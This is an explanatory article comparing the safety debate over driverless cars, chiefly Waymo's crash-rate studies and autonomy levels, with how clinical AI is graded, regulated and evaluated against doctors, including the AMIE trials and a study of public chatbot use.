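# Self-driving cars and AI in medicine: what the safety debate about one teaches about the other

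## Self-driving cars, clinical AI and why people compare them

A self-driving car has software that does some or all of the driving. Clinical AI is software that helps diagnose, triage or treat patients. The two technologies have little in common as machines, but both can kill someone by making a wrong decision, and both do work that until recently required a licensed human. For about a decade, doctors, engineers and ethicists have looked to self-driving cars for guidance on what medicine should do with its software, some treating them as a model and others as a warning.

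Self-driving cars are further along than clinical AI. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, sells driverless taxi rides in several American cities, and Tesla and Amazon's Zoox run smaller services. In *Why We Demand Perfect Machines Yet Tolerate Human Carnage*, the neurosurgeon Jonathan Slotkin writes that Waymo's cars have driven more than 220 million miles, with far fewer serious crashes than human drivers have on the same roads, according to the company's own figures.

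Most clinical AI still advises a clinician, who then decides. A few products are autonomous clinical AI, meaning that their output takes effect without a clinician approving each case. *Autonomous AI systems in the face of liability, regulations and costs* (Agustina Saenz, Harned and colleagues, 2023) gives two examples. American regulators approved LumineticsCore to diagnose diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that can blind people with diabetes, and the European Union approved ChestLink to write reports on normal chest X-rays.

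### The levels of driving automation

The standard scale for driving automation comes from SAE International, an engineering body formerly called the Society of Automotive Engineers, which first issued it in 2014. The official names in the table below come from SAE's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021). The duties and examples come from the chart in *Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a handout from PAVE, a public education campaign.

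| Level | SAE's name | What the software does | What the human does | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No Driving Automation | Warns, or helps for a moment | Drives | Automatic emergency braking |
| 1 | Driver Assistance | Steers, or controls speed | Drives and supervises constantly | Adaptive cruise control |
| 2 | Partial Driving Automation | Steers and controls speed | Drives and supervises constantly | Lane centering together with adaptive cruise control |
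| 3 | Conditional Driving Automation | Drives, in limited conditions | Takes over on request | Traffic jam chauffeur |
| 4 | High Driving Automation | Drives, in limited conditions | Never has to take over | Local driverless taxi |
| 5 | Full Driving Automation | Drives everywhere, in all conditions | Never has to take over | Level 4 without the limits |

The important distinction is between Levels 2 and 3. At Level 2 and below, the person in the driver's seat is driving, even with feet off the pedals and hands off the wheel, while at Level 3 and above the software is driving whenever the feature is on.

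In everyday speech, "driver assistance" usually means Level 2, where software steers and brakes while a human must watch the road and stays responsible. SAE uses the term for Level 1. A driverless car is Level 4. It does all the driving within set operating limits, such as one city or certain kinds of weather, and nobody expects a human to take over. Engineers call these limits the "operational design domain".

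Much of the public debate fails to distinguish driver assistance from driverless cars. Slotkin points out that many of the most frightening headlines concern the millions of cars with driver assistance. In *Self-driving doctors?*, an article for the radiology news site AuntMinnie, Eran Rubens, a technology executive at Philips Healthcare, described one such case, a fatal crash of a Tesla Model S. Federal investigators found that for most of the trip the car's Autopilot system required hands on the wheel and detected none. Under the SAE definitions, a driver who stops watching the road still has the role of driver. The crash is therefore evidence about a human and a machine sharing a task, and it reveals little about how a car designed to drive alone would have done. Nor can a car always be classified by a single SAE level, because SAE assigns a level to whichever feature is running and one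 car may have several.

### Levels of autonomy in medicine

In 2020 Danielle Bitterman, Hugo Aerts and Raymond Mak proposed five levels of autonomy for medical AI. *Defining autonomy in medical AI*, a short statement of the proposal from Harvard's program on AI in medicine, explains that they did so because a product's intended autonomy is a critical part of its risk, and nobody had worked out the range in detail.

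Saenz and colleagues give an example from each end of such a scale. At the low end, software shows a radiologist the probability that an X-ray is abnormal, and the radiologist reads the image. At the high end, software picks out the normal X-rays and writes their reports, and no radiologist sees them.

*Real-World and Regulatory Perspectives of Artificial Intelligence in Cardiovascular Imaging* bases levels of autonomy on three things: who monitors the patient and responds when something happens, whether there is a backup if the software fails, and the setting in which it runs. A car's passengers stay in roughly the same setting wherever they go, but the same diagnostic program may run in a teaching hospital with specialists nearby or in a clinic with none.

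In *When Doctors and AI Interact*, Verdicchio and Perin (2022) criticize the adoption of the car scheme in medicine. They also oppose fully automating medicine, because they argue that only humans can bear responsibility for harm.

Medicine also has no single agreed scale for autonomy, and the competing scales define the highest level differently. The cardiovascular imaging review puts LumineticsCore, under its earlier name IDx-DR, at full automation. *The Path to Self-Evolving Clinical Systems* (2026) has three levels and reserves the highest for software that runs an entire workflow, from checking the quality of an image to scheduling the follow-up visit. By that measure no current system fully qualifies. What "fully autonomous" means in medicine therefore depends on the task, which is a single decision in the first review and a whole course of work in the second. On the car scale, LumineticsCore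 would be closest to Level 4, since it acts alone but only on one disease.

### Who regulates what in the United States

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), a federal agency, writes the safety rules for vehicles. Under its guidance on automated driving, NHTSA regulates the design and performance of vehicles, while the states regulate human drivers and the operation of vehicles. Each state therefore decides whether a company may carry passengers with no one at the wheel, and the states have taken different approaches. In *Lessons From the Integration of AI Across Other Industries*, Daniel Chu (2026) contrasts Arizona, where the governor's orders of 2015 and 2018 relied on open reporting and companies' internal safety arguments, with California, which settled early on particular performance figures and divided regulation among several agencies. Chu, who used to work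 at Waymo, prefers Arizona's approach.

In medicine, the federal Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates devices, including software that diagnoses disease. It authorizes each device for a stated "intended use", which is roughly equivalent to a car's operating limits. States regulate the practice of medicine. Their boards license doctors and can revoke those licenses, and states have recently begun trials of AI prescribing.

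Both divisions of labor between federal and state regulators assume that the machine and the person using it are separate. A driverless car is both the vehicle and the driver. If it blocks a fire engine, that is a failure of the product, which the federal government regulates, and also a driving error, which the state regulates. Autonomous clinical AI creates the same overlap. The FDA treats software that diagnoses patients without a doctor as a device, but states otherwise reserve diagnosis for people with a license.

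### How the comparison developed

In 2017, Rubens proposed that medicine borrow the car industry's levels of automation. He had been struck by a talk in which Gill Pratt, head of the Toyota Research Institute, asked whether people would accept a self-driving car that was as safe as a human driver, or one twice as safe, and how safe would be safe enough. Rubens thought the question applied directly to medicine.

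His AuntMinnie article also sketched how the levels might apply to medicine. Limits on where a car may drive itself would correspond to limits on the type of exam or the patient's condition, and the driver's supervision to the clinician's review and approval. He added the effect on the patient, which the car scale lacks, because sorting people by risk differs from prescribing their treatment. Standard levels might then allow different regulatory paths for different products.

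Later papers added detail to the sketch. *Levels of Autonomous Radiology* followed the five levels of 2020 with a scale modelled on SAE's in 2022. In June 2026, *A six-level clinical autonomy framework for artificial intelligence in dentistry* gave its levels a "clinical operating domain", nearly the same as Rubens's idea of limits on exams and patients.

In *What AI in Health Care Can Learn from the Long Road to Autonomous Vehicles*, published in NEJM Catalyst, a journal on health care delivery, Norden and Shah considered how quickly medicine should automate. They observed that the self-driving car industry had advanced gradually and had still not reached complete autonomy. They advised medicine to assist physicians first and leave full automation for later, if it came at all. They thought replacing the human might work for vehicles, but in health care they preferred software that adds to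 what a doctor can do.

By 2026 driverless taxis were common in parts of San Francisco, and people were drawing opposite lessons from them. Robert Wachter, who chairs the Department of Medicine at the University of California, San Francisco, takes one about once a week and sometimes naps in the back. In KevinMD's *Gradually, then suddenly* (2026), a podcast interview, he nevertheless used the cars to argue for patience. He said the industry began with cruise control and automatic braking, then drove millions of miles with a human watching before it removed the driver. He contrasted this with Cruise, General Motors' driverless car company, which he said was out of business within a year after one of its cars ran over a woman and nearly killed her. He didn't mention that Cruise had also left part of what happened out of its report to federal regulators. Wachter fears that one death caused by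 AI could set medicine back five years. He wants hospitals to build trust on low-stakes jobs such as writing notes before moving on to diagnosis.

Chu, now at the genetic testing company 23andMe, told a workshop on cancer policy that in the early 2010s most people in the self-driving industry saw step-by-step driver assistance as the realistic path and thought full autonomy was very far off. Waymo pursued full autonomy instead, he said. It concluded that people monitoring excellent software stop noticing its rare errors, so it removed the human monitor. Chu suggested that cancer AI start with high-volume screening for breast and lung cancer and pass rare cases to clinicians, much as Waymo started in Phoenix because of its steady weather and street grid.

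Wachter and Chu both describe gradual release, but they differ over what should expand. Wachter would expand the software's authority, from clerical work up to diagnosis, with a doctor watching along the way. Chu would grant full authority early, within narrow limits, and then widen those limits. Waymo's history gives some support to each approach, since the company used drivers to monitor its cars for years and expanded city by city. It gives less support to the idea that cruise control was a stage on the way to self-driving cars, because carmakers sold cruise control to people who kept driving.

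People in medicine have also begun to argue for self-driving cars. In May 2026, Slotkin and the cardiologist Eric Topol organized an open letter from doctors and nurses urging governments to remove obstacles to driverless cars, according to Axios' *Doctors rally behind autonomous vehicles as public health issue* (2026). Slotkin thinks car companies are ahead of hospitals in publishing evidence of safety but behind them in helping people feel safe.

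That August, an essay in the medical journal JAMA, *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?*, argued that AI alone is likely to give better care than doctors using AI. But the head of the American Medical Association said in Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (2026) that "physicians have to be in the loop."

### The argument from analogy

People who invoke the cars seldom spell out the whole argument. In its most ambitious form it goes like this:

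1. Driverless cars and autonomous clinical AI both replace error-prone humans in life-and-death decisions.
2. Researchers can measure both against the humans they replace.
3. Society has already learned how to judge driverless cars.
4. Therefore the rules that suit driverless cars also suit autonomous clinical AI.

Clinical AI may not replace anyone in the way a driverless taxi does, which is a problem for the claim about replacement. The taxi takes over the entire trip, while ChestLink takes over one step in a patient's care, and the patient still has a doctor who ordered the X-ray. Saenz and colleagues note that health care staff can still review the results of a fully autonomous system. A laboratory test may be the better comparison for such a product. But the more steps software takes over, the more it resembles the taxi.

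Measuring a machine's safety requires a human baseline to compare it with. Driving has one, since federal figures for 2023, which Chu cites, work out to one fatal crash every 79.4 million miles and one injury crash every 1.3 million. But a federal order requires companies to report crashes and not miles driven, so the machine's crash rate can't always be calculated.

In medicine, the human error rate is uncertain. Ezekiel Emanuel, a co-author of the JAMA essay, says of doctors' misdiagnoses in an interview with Ron Southwick (2026), *Ezekiel Emanuel*, "We know it's high, but we don't know exactly how high." It is also unclear what to count. Sumant Ranji, in *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD, on "Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians"*, cites a randomized trial in Kenyan clinics where an AI system improved the records of diagnoses and treatment plans but did not change how often treatment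 failed.

In the summer of 2026, society was still learning how to judge self-driving cars. Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026) reported that NHTSA was only preparing to ask for comment on which driving skills a driverless car must have and how to test them. Waymo had just recalled thousands of vehicles after some drove through construction zones at speed, and its cars had repeatedly failed to slow or stop for school buses. A defender of the analogy could answer that medicine can learn from self-driving cars even before the rules are finished, since Wachter and Chu draw their lessons mostly from what the companies did.

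Even if all three premises are true, the conclusion follows only if no other difference between roads and clinics matters to the rules. One difference that might matter is how quickly harm is discovered. A crash is usually obvious within seconds, and police and insurers record it. A missed cancer may be discovered years later in another hospital, where nobody connects it with the software that read the scan.

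## What crash rates show about driverless cars

A crash rate is the number of crashes divided by the number of miles driven. To learn whether a driverless car is safer than a human driver, researchers compare its crash rate with the rate for people doing the same kind of driving. It is hard to measure both rates the same way. Depending on how researchers count minor crashes, the same cars can look much safer than people or much more dangerous.

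### How researchers build the human baseline

Crash rates differ greatly between cities, and dense streets are riskier than quiet ones, so a national average is a poor baseline for a driverless taxi in San Francisco. Researchers divide the number of human crashes in police records for the cities where driverless cars operate by government estimates of the miles people drive there. Waymo has driven few driverless miles on freeways, so they also leave freeway crashes and miles out of the human figures.

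Researchers who compare driverless cars with human drivers have to count crashed vehicles rather than crashes. Suppose two people each drive 100 miles and then collide. There has been one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has crashed after 100. A driverless taxi company's record is like the individual driver's, because it includes every crash involving one of its cars. In 2022, American police recorded about 1.9 crashes per million miles but 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles, according to figures cited in Waymo's published safety data. Comparing a fleet's record with the lower figure makes human drivers look much safer than they are.

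Minor crashes are the hardest to compare. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, estimates in *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) that around half of all human crashes and a third of injury crashes go unreported. Companies with driverless cars have had to report nearly every crash. NHTSA's Standing General Order, in force since 2021, requires them to report crashes in which the automation was on at some point in the 30 seconds before impact. Until June 2025 it covered even trivial damage, so scraping a car's underside while turning into a parking lot counted as a crash. NHTSA has since raised the threshold closer to the one for human drivers, but people still fail to report crashes that meet it, often to keep their insurance premiums down, and companies have more to lose by not reporting.

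Researchers can correct for unreported crashes by human drivers by adding an estimate of them to the human total, or by removing the driverless crashes that a person would not have reported. Waymo uses the first method for its injury figures, and the IIHS used the second.

### The IIHS study

*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a July 2026 paper by three IIHS researchers, compared Waymo's driverless cars with human drivers in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin from 2021 to 2024. The researchers began with 1,692 reports that companies had filed under the federal order. Many were duplicates, leaving 977 separate incidents. They then removed about a quarter of these because the car was on private property, a human was driving, or the incident wasn't really a crash, such as when a parking gate came down on the car.

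That left 736 crashes, from all companies. The three researchers read the company's description of each crash and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police if the car had been an ordinary one, without expensive sensors or a well-known company's name on it. At least two of them had to agree. They decided 159 crashes, or 22%, met or might meet this standard. Waymo's cars were in 89 of these, and in 64 of those 89 the Waymo car had no human driver.

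Waymo's cars had 1.28 crashes per million miles over about 50 million driverless miles. Human drivers had 4.06 crashes per million miles over about 222 billion miles in the same places and years. Waymo's rate was 68% lower, with a margin of error from 60% to 75%. Its rate of injury crashes was 81% lower, at 0.28 per million miles compared with 1.49 for human drivers.

The result depends heavily on the question about the reasonable person. Before the researchers asked it, Waymo's driverless cars had 372 crashes on the list. Dividing all of those by the same miles gives 7.4 crashes per million miles, more than 80% above the human rate. That comparison would be unfair, because it would count even scratched bumpers for Waymo but only police-reported crashes for human drivers. The researchers tried not to favor Waymo by counting all 64 crashes, although they were sure of only 25 and had marked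 the other 39 "maybe". Without the "maybe" cases, Waymo's rate would have been 88% lower than the human one.

The researchers also checked their judgments against signs that the police had been involved. They found such signs in 68% of the crashes they had rated reportable, 42% of the "maybe" group and 16% of those they had discarded. The 16% could matter because the discarded group was so large, but counting every crash with police involvement would give about 180 for all companies, compared with the 159 the researchers kept. If Waymo's share followed the same pattern, its advantage would shrink only slightly.

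### Why the cities differ

The gap between Waymo and human drivers varied a good deal from city to city, as Teoh and colleagues reported:

| City | Waymo's driverless miles (millions) | Waymo crashes per million miles | Human crashes per million miles | Waymo's rate compared with humans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 28.2 | 1.10 | 4.63 | 76% lower |
| San Francisco | 16.0 | 1.56 | 2.40 | 35% lower |
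| Los Angeles | 5.2 | 1.16 | 4.01 | 71% lower |
| Austin | 0.6 | 3.60 | 3.48 | 4% higher |
| All four | 50.0 | 1.28 | 4.06 | 68% lower |

The Austin result means very little. At the human rate, Waymo's cars would have had 1.9 crashes there, and they had two.

In the other three cities Waymo's rate hardly changed, while the human rate in Phoenix was almost double that in San Francisco. Among the large cities, Waymo's advantage was smallest in San Francisco, mainly because the human rate there was so low. The overall figure of 68% combines the results from all the cities, and more than half of the miles come from Phoenix, where the gap was widest. If Waymo had driven four-fifths of its miles in San Francisco and the rest in Phoenix, with each city's rates unchanged, its overall advantage over human drivers with the same mix would have been about 48%, even though its cars would have been no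 worse.

The human and Waymo miles also came from different mixes of cities. Los Angeles supplied 41% of the human miles but only 10% of Waymo's. Weighting the human rates by Waymo's mix lowers its advantage only from 68% to 67%, but the mismatch could matter much more as the company moves into new cities.

The human baseline is also less reliable than its billions of miles suggest. Official estimates of human driving on these roads fell by 18% in Phoenix in 2024 and rose by 29% in San Francisco, although the number of crashes barely changed in either city. Teoh and colleagues suspect an error in the data or a change in how states report. These shifts raised the estimated human crash rate in Phoenix and lowered it in San Francisco in the year when Waymo did most of its driving. Arizona also sets a lower damage threshold for police reports, $300 compared with $1,000 in California and Texas,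 which tends to raise the human rate in Phoenix. The researchers found that the odd mileage estimates did not substantially change their conclusions, but they did not adjust the rates for Arizona's lower threshold. The figures for individual cities deserve less trust than the overall figure.

The San Francisco comparison has a further problem because the IIHS baseline covers the whole urban area, including Oakland, while Waymo's cars drove mostly within the city.

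### Waymo's own figures

Waymo publishes a running comparison of its cars' crashes with those expected of human drivers. Through June 2026, its cars had gone 271.3 million miles without a human driver. Waymo reports 82% fewer crashes with any injury than human drivers would have had over the same distance, and 95% fewer with a serious injury or a death. The 95% figure is based on about three crashes, compared with 58 expected for human drivers. Waymo accepts that it can't yet draw a conclusion about deaths alone.

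The reduction in crashes also varies by crash type. Waymo's cars had 15 injury crashes at intersections, compared with the 404 predicted by the baseline, and 88 rear-end injury crashes, compared with a predicted 169. A careful driver can avoid most collisions at an intersection but can do much less to avoid being hit from behind.

Waymo's 82% reduction in injury crashes is very close to the 81% that the IIHS found for injuries. But Waymo counts 0.67 injury crashes per million miles for its own cars and 3.77 for human drivers, both more than twice the IIHS rates. This is roughly what one would expect if both comparisons were fair, because a looser definition of an injury crash should raise both rates together.

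The two estimates disagree in San Francisco. Waymo's injury crash rate there is 76% below that of human drivers according to the IIHS figures and 90% below according to Waymo, whose estimate is its best for any of the three largest cities. The gap comes from the human baseline. Waymo raises human injury rates to allow for the 32% of injury crashes that federal researchers think go unreported. In Phoenix and Los Angeles, that correction alone would bring the IIHS baseline very close to Waymo's. In San Francisco, it would bring the IIHS baseline to about 1.9 injury crashes per million miles, compared with Waymo's 6.71. Most of the remaining difference probably comes from Waymo's second adjustment, which gives more weight to the human crash rate in the parts of a city where its cars drive most.

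That adjustment is reasonable in principle, because a robotaxi ride through downtown San Francisco replaces a human drive through the same area, not one through the suburbs. But it is a model designed by Waymo, which benefits from it. Waymo publishes the underlying data so that others can repeat the calculation. Until more of them do, the IIHS study is a useful but cruder check by people who don't work for Waymo, and it still finds a large advantage.

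The methods come from papers in the journal *Traffic Injury Prevention*, written largely by Waymo staff. The first, by Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2023), covered 7.14 million driverless miles, and the published version found a rate of police-reported crashes 55% below that of human drivers. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025) extended the work to 56.7 million miles and split the crashes into eleven types. Peer review tests whether the method is sound and the conclusions follow, but Waymo is still evaluating its own cars. Even the IIHS had to rely on Waymo for the mileage and crash descriptions.

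Injury figures are also hard to compare because driverless cars often travel empty. In 31 of the 64 Waymo crashes that the IIHS counted, nobody was in the Waymo car, whereas a human-driven car always has at least one person in it who could be hurt. In *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, Jang (2026) found that 28% of the more serious crashes involving several companies' driverless cars had injured someone, against 66% of comparable human crashes. When the driverless car had people inside, the share was 44%, so empty cars explained about 42% of the gap.

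Waymo replies that its figures include injuries to anyone in the crash, such as a cyclist or the people in the other car. It adds that airbags go off whether or not anyone is in the car, and that crashes in which any vehicle's airbag deployed are also down by 82%. The airbag figure is a strong reply because empty seats cannot explain it. An empty car that hurts nobody also benefits the public, unless empty trips add a great deal of traffic. At Waymo's injury rate, its cars would have to drive more than five miles for every mile of human driving they replaced before injuries rose.

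### Objections to the comparison

Critics of these figures often point out that the human baseline includes people who are drunk, exhausted or looking at their phones. Beating that average is easier than beating a good driver. Waymo made much the same point in *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020), arguing that a comparison with drivers at their worst would be too easy, and set out to find how a safe driver would behave.

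Nobody knows how many miles sober, attentive people drive, so nobody can calculate their crash rate. Waymo judges how well its software avoids collisions by comparing it with an imaginary driver who is unimpaired and watching the hazard, but this comparison can't provide a baseline crash rate for real roads. Teoh and colleagues consider it legitimate to compare the cars either with how people actually drive or with how they could drive. The first comparison matters more to someone deciding whether robotaxis will reduce injuries in a city, and the second to a careful driver deciding whether to take one.

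The existing figures allow a rough comparison between Waymo and good drivers. To match Waymo, good drivers would need a police-reported crash rate less than a third of the average and an injury crash rate less than a fifth of the average. Some drivers may well be that good, though even the best are sometimes hit by someone else, and the crash rates include those collisions.

Another objection is that Waymo keeps changing its software, so the 271 million miles cover many different versions, and the current one has driven only some of them. More than four-fifths of those miles also date from after the period that the IIHS studied. Waymo answers that researchers have long pooled different products, as when they measured automatic emergency braking across several carmakers, and that smaller slices of data would give less certain results. The yearly figures in the IIHS study offer some reassurance,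 since Waymo's crash rate fell from 1.75 per million miles in 2023 to 1.18 in 2024 as the service grew.

Still, a yearly average would show only a large change. An update could introduce a dangerous fault in one rare situation without changing the overall rate. Waymo accepts that the crash record can't be used to certify a new release, and says it relies on separate tests and a safety case for that. The crash record is evidence that those internal checks have worked so far.

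Waymo's record also doesn't show how safe other companies' cars are, so a regulator who treated driverless cars as a single product could misjudge some of them. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) compared driverless cars in San Francisco with human ride-hail drivers. Waymo's crash rate was below the human rate over about a million miles, while Cruise's was well above it over about three-quarters of a million. Companies report more minor crashes than people do, which may account for part of Cruise's high rate. That is much less likely to explain the gap between Cruise and Waymo, because both worked in the same city under the same reporting rules.

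The last common objection to all these rates is that they count every crash a car is in, regardless of blame, even if it was stopped at a red light. In the IIHS study, the Waymo car struck the other vehicle in only 11 of its 64 crashes. The researchers thought it was the main contributor in five crashes and were unsure about five more. Waymo's defenders can reasonably say that the crash rate understates how well its cars drive.

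A driverless car that brakes abruptly may cause others to run into it without getting the blame. Counting every crash, whoever is at fault, includes these collisions in the car's rate. Waymo's cars were rear-ended 40% less often than human-driven ones, although with only 13 such crashes, the true difference could be zero. But if a driverless car stops suddenly and two cars behind it hit each other, the crash isn't included in its rate, because police records leave out vehicles that touched nothing and Waymo follows the same rule.

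Insurance claims come closer to measuring responsibility, because people file liability claims against the party they say caused the harm. Waymo (2024) described a study with the reinsurance company Swiss Re that covered about 25 million driverless miles. Waymo had 88% fewer claims for property damage and 92% fewer for bodily injury than the average human driver. The reductions were 86% and 90% compared with people driving recent models, which have better safety equipment. This second comparison slightly weakens the complaint that the human baseline is too easy to beat, though it may still include drunk drivers. A claim is not a finding of fault, and Waymo was a partner in the study, but the claims come from the people who were hit, who have good reason to file them.

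### Crashes without miles

Nobody can repeat the IIHS comparison for Zoox, Tesla or any other company, because NHTSA's order requires companies to report their crashes but not how far they drive. Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* notes that Waymo is the only major robotaxi operator to publish its driverless mileage. Researchers could calculate a crash rate for Cruise only because California's regulators had collected some mileage data themselves.

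The IIHS found ten Zoox crashes from 2021 to 2024 that a person might have reported to the police. Ten crashes would be an excellent record over 20 million miles but a terrible one over 200,000, so the count can't be judged without the mileage. The crash-reporting order was reasonable for its original purpose of helping NHTSA find defects and force recalls, since one alarming crash may be enough to start an investigation, but it is poorly suited to measuring how safe the cars are. IIHS president David Harkey said the present system "isn't good enough to allow continuous monitoring of a large-scale expansion." Teoh and colleagues want companies to report their miles every month, by place and by whether a human was supervising.

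Jang asked whether driverless cars, when they crash, have the same kinds of crashes as human drivers. This comparison doesn't require mileage, so he could include every company that files crash reports. He used a language model to sort the reports' written descriptions into the categories the government uses for human crashes, and compared 828 incidents from 2021 to 2024 with a national sample of police-reported crashes.

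Two differences appeared under every definition of a serious crash that he used. Crashes in which one vehicle turns across another's path, such as a left turn in front of oncoming traffic, made up a much smaller share of crashes for driverless cars than for human drivers (between 23% and 46% of the human share). So did crashes involving no other road user (between 19% and 56% of the human share). The finding about turns is less certain because there is no direct way to check, using the federal data, how well the model identified them.

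Other differences disappeared when Jang looked more closely. When he counted any crash that led to a tow as serious, the share of serious crashes that happened while reversing seemed ten times as high for driverless cars as for human drivers. But companies often tow a driverless car because it can't resume driving itself, even when the damage is slight. When he counted only tows of the other vehicle, no serious reversing crashes remained.

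The mix of crash types doesn't show how often a car crashes. If one company's cars had ten times as many crashes of every type as another's, the two companies would look identical in this part of the study. Jang got closer to a rate by using rear-end collisions. Assuming a car gets hit from behind roughly in proportion to how much it drives, the number of times it was struck can stand in for the missing miles. Human drivers as a group strike and get struck equally often, while driverless cars struck another vehicle about once for every eight times they were struck.

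The method makes driverless cars look safer than they are if they brake oddly and get hit from behind more often as a result. Jang found no sign of this, because driverless cars were no more likely than human-driven cars to be standing still in rear-end collisions. Most of the driverless crashes in his comparison involved Waymo cars. When he excluded them, the estimate stayed about the same, but the margin of error ranged from never striking another car to striking one nearly half as often as being struck.

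## How to tell whether clinical AI is better than doctors

Researchers have no single figure for clinical AI that does the job of injury crashes per million miles for driverless cars.

### Why medicine has no crash rate

Doctors often disagree about the right answer. *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, at two clinics in Kano, Nigeria. Community health workers examined patients and drafted care plans, then read the model's comments and could revise their plans. A physician at the clinic separately examined and treated each patient, and later rated the original and final plans without knowing which was which.

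Academic physicians who read a sample of the written notes rated the AI-assisted plans higher, but the physicians who had examined the patients saw little or no improvement. With the model's advice, the health workers ordered fewer malaria tests that would have come back negative, but more such tests for anemia and urinary tract infections. They didn't detect significantly more disease.

The physicians at the clinic could judge better, because notes don't show what a health worker forgot to ask. But reviewing notes is easier than having a second doctor examine every patient, and Abaluck and colleagues observe that most researchers evaluate language models from past records.

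Harm from an omission appears slowly and looks like the effects of the disease. If software overlooks a tumor and the patient later dies, the death certificate will list cancer as the cause. When a passenger breaks a leg in a car crash, the cause is obvious. To detect harm from omissions, researchers usually have to compare large groups of similar patients and see whether one group does worse.

Driving is also a single job, however varied, while medicine consists of thousands. The error rate of software that reads mammograms can't be used to judge how well a chatbot adjusts insulin doses. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) ran a large trial of AI advice in Kenyan clinics. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, they called the choice of which outcome to measure for a general-purpose tool an open question. A measure tied to one disease would miss most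 of what the tool does.

Researchers therefore use measures ranging from ratings of mock consultations to counts of patient outcomes. The easiest to collect are the least direct measures of patients' health.

### Simulated consultations

The best-known simulated comparison tested Google's Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer (AMIE), a language model adapted for talking to patients. *Towards Conversational Diagnostic AI* (Tu, Palepu and colleagues, 2024) used a format from medical schools, which test students on actors trained to play patients. Each actor followed a script in two text chats, one with AMIE and one with a primary care doctor, without knowing which was which. AMIE and the doctor then each listed possible diagnoses and proposed a plan. Specialists who knew the scripted diagnosis rated both, also without knowing which was which.

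The version published in Nature, *Towards conversational diagnostic artificial intelligence*, covered 159 scenarios. AMIE's diagnoses were more accurate than the doctors'. The specialists preferred AMIE on 30 of 32 measures and the actors on 25 of 26, including how well it communicated.

The format favored AMIE because the doctors weren't used to treating patients by text chat, as Tu and colleagues acknowledge, and couldn't examine anyone or hear a patient's voice. AMIE also wrote more than the doctors, which may have raised its scores for thoroughness.

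In an additional analysis, Tu and colleagues gave AMIE the transcripts of the doctors' chats. Its diagnoses were about as accurate as those it made from its own chats, and both sets were more accurate than the doctors'. This suggests that the doctors had collected the information they needed, but AMIE made better use of it. Another language model scored the diagnoses in this analysis, though its scores broadly agreed with the specialists'.

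Google has since tried AMIE on real patients. In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI*, Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues (2026) had 100 adults chat with a newer version up to five days before an urgent care appointment at a Boston clinic. A physician watched every chat and never had to stop one. Eight weeks later, researchers looked up each patient's final diagnosis in the medical record. That diagnosis was on AMIE's list of possibilities in 90% of cases and among the first three in 75%.

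This time, raters who didn't know the source judged AMIE's diagnoses and the doctors' to be of similar quality, and found no significant difference in how appropriate or safe the treatment plans were. The doctors' plans were more practical and more cost-effective.

But these doctors had more information than the ones who met the actors, because they saw the patients and the researchers had sent them AMIE's transcript and list of diagnoses beforehand. The comparison was therefore between AMIE and doctors who had AMIE's help. Some of the doctors whose records supplied the final diagnoses had also seen AMIE's suggestions, which could have made AMIE look more accurate than it was. The clinic had excluded emergencies, pregnant patients and anyone with a mental health complaint. Brodeur and colleagues presented the work as a test of feasibility, and it is reasonable evidence that AMIE can interview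 real patients safely under supervision.

### Members of the public using chatbots

AMIE's makers measured the software's conclusions, but when people consult a chatbot at home, their own conclusions matter. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, a randomized study published in Nature Medicine in 2026, Bean, Payne and colleagues gave 1,298 people in Britain written descriptions of medical problems. The ten scenarios included a student with a sudden, severe headache. Participants had to list the conditions that might explain the symptoms and decide what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance.

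The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or to a control group. People in the control group used whatever they normally would at home, mostly internet searches or their own knowledge.

| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right course of action |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone, given the full scenario | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the models | Under 34.5% | Under 44.2% |

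The control group and the chatbot users did about equally well at choosing what to do, but the control group had 1.76 times the odds of naming a relevant condition.

In 16 of 30 conversations that Bean and colleagues read closely, the person's first message left out important details. The models still mentioned a relevant condition in roughly two-thirds to three-quarters of all conversations, but people often failed to include it in their answers. The models also gave inconsistent advice. When two people described the symptoms of a bleed around the brain in very similar words, the model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

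Tests without real users would not have predicted these results. In some scenarios, a model answered more than 80% of exam questions on the relevant conditions correctly, while fewer than 20% of the people using it got the scenario right. Bean and colleagues also replaced the human participants with a language model playing the patient. These simulated patients did better than real people, and how often they named the right conditions in a scenario was unrelated to how often people did. Adam Mahdi, the senior author, had suspected that neat questions were a poor substitute for patients. "Medicine is messy, is incomplete; it's stochastic," he said, according to The Star's *Health advice from AI Chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* (2026).

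Ezekiel Emanuel and Abe Baker-Butler, who co-wrote the JAMA essay in favor of autonomous AI, think the study was badly designed. In a reply that Wachter (2026) published in his newsletter, in *Straw Men and Doormen, Revisited*, they object that the participants were passing on someone else's case rather than describing their own symptoms. A participant who read about the worst headache of a person's life might tell the chatbot about a "bad headache". They think a patient who had that headache would not make this mistake.

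The objection has some force, because a person in pain can answer follow-up questions that a written scenario doesn't cover and has more reason to take care. But the control group worked from the same scenarios, so secondhand symptoms can't fully explain why the chatbots failed to help. They could explain part of it, since chatbot users had to put the case into their own words and people relying on their own knowledge did not.

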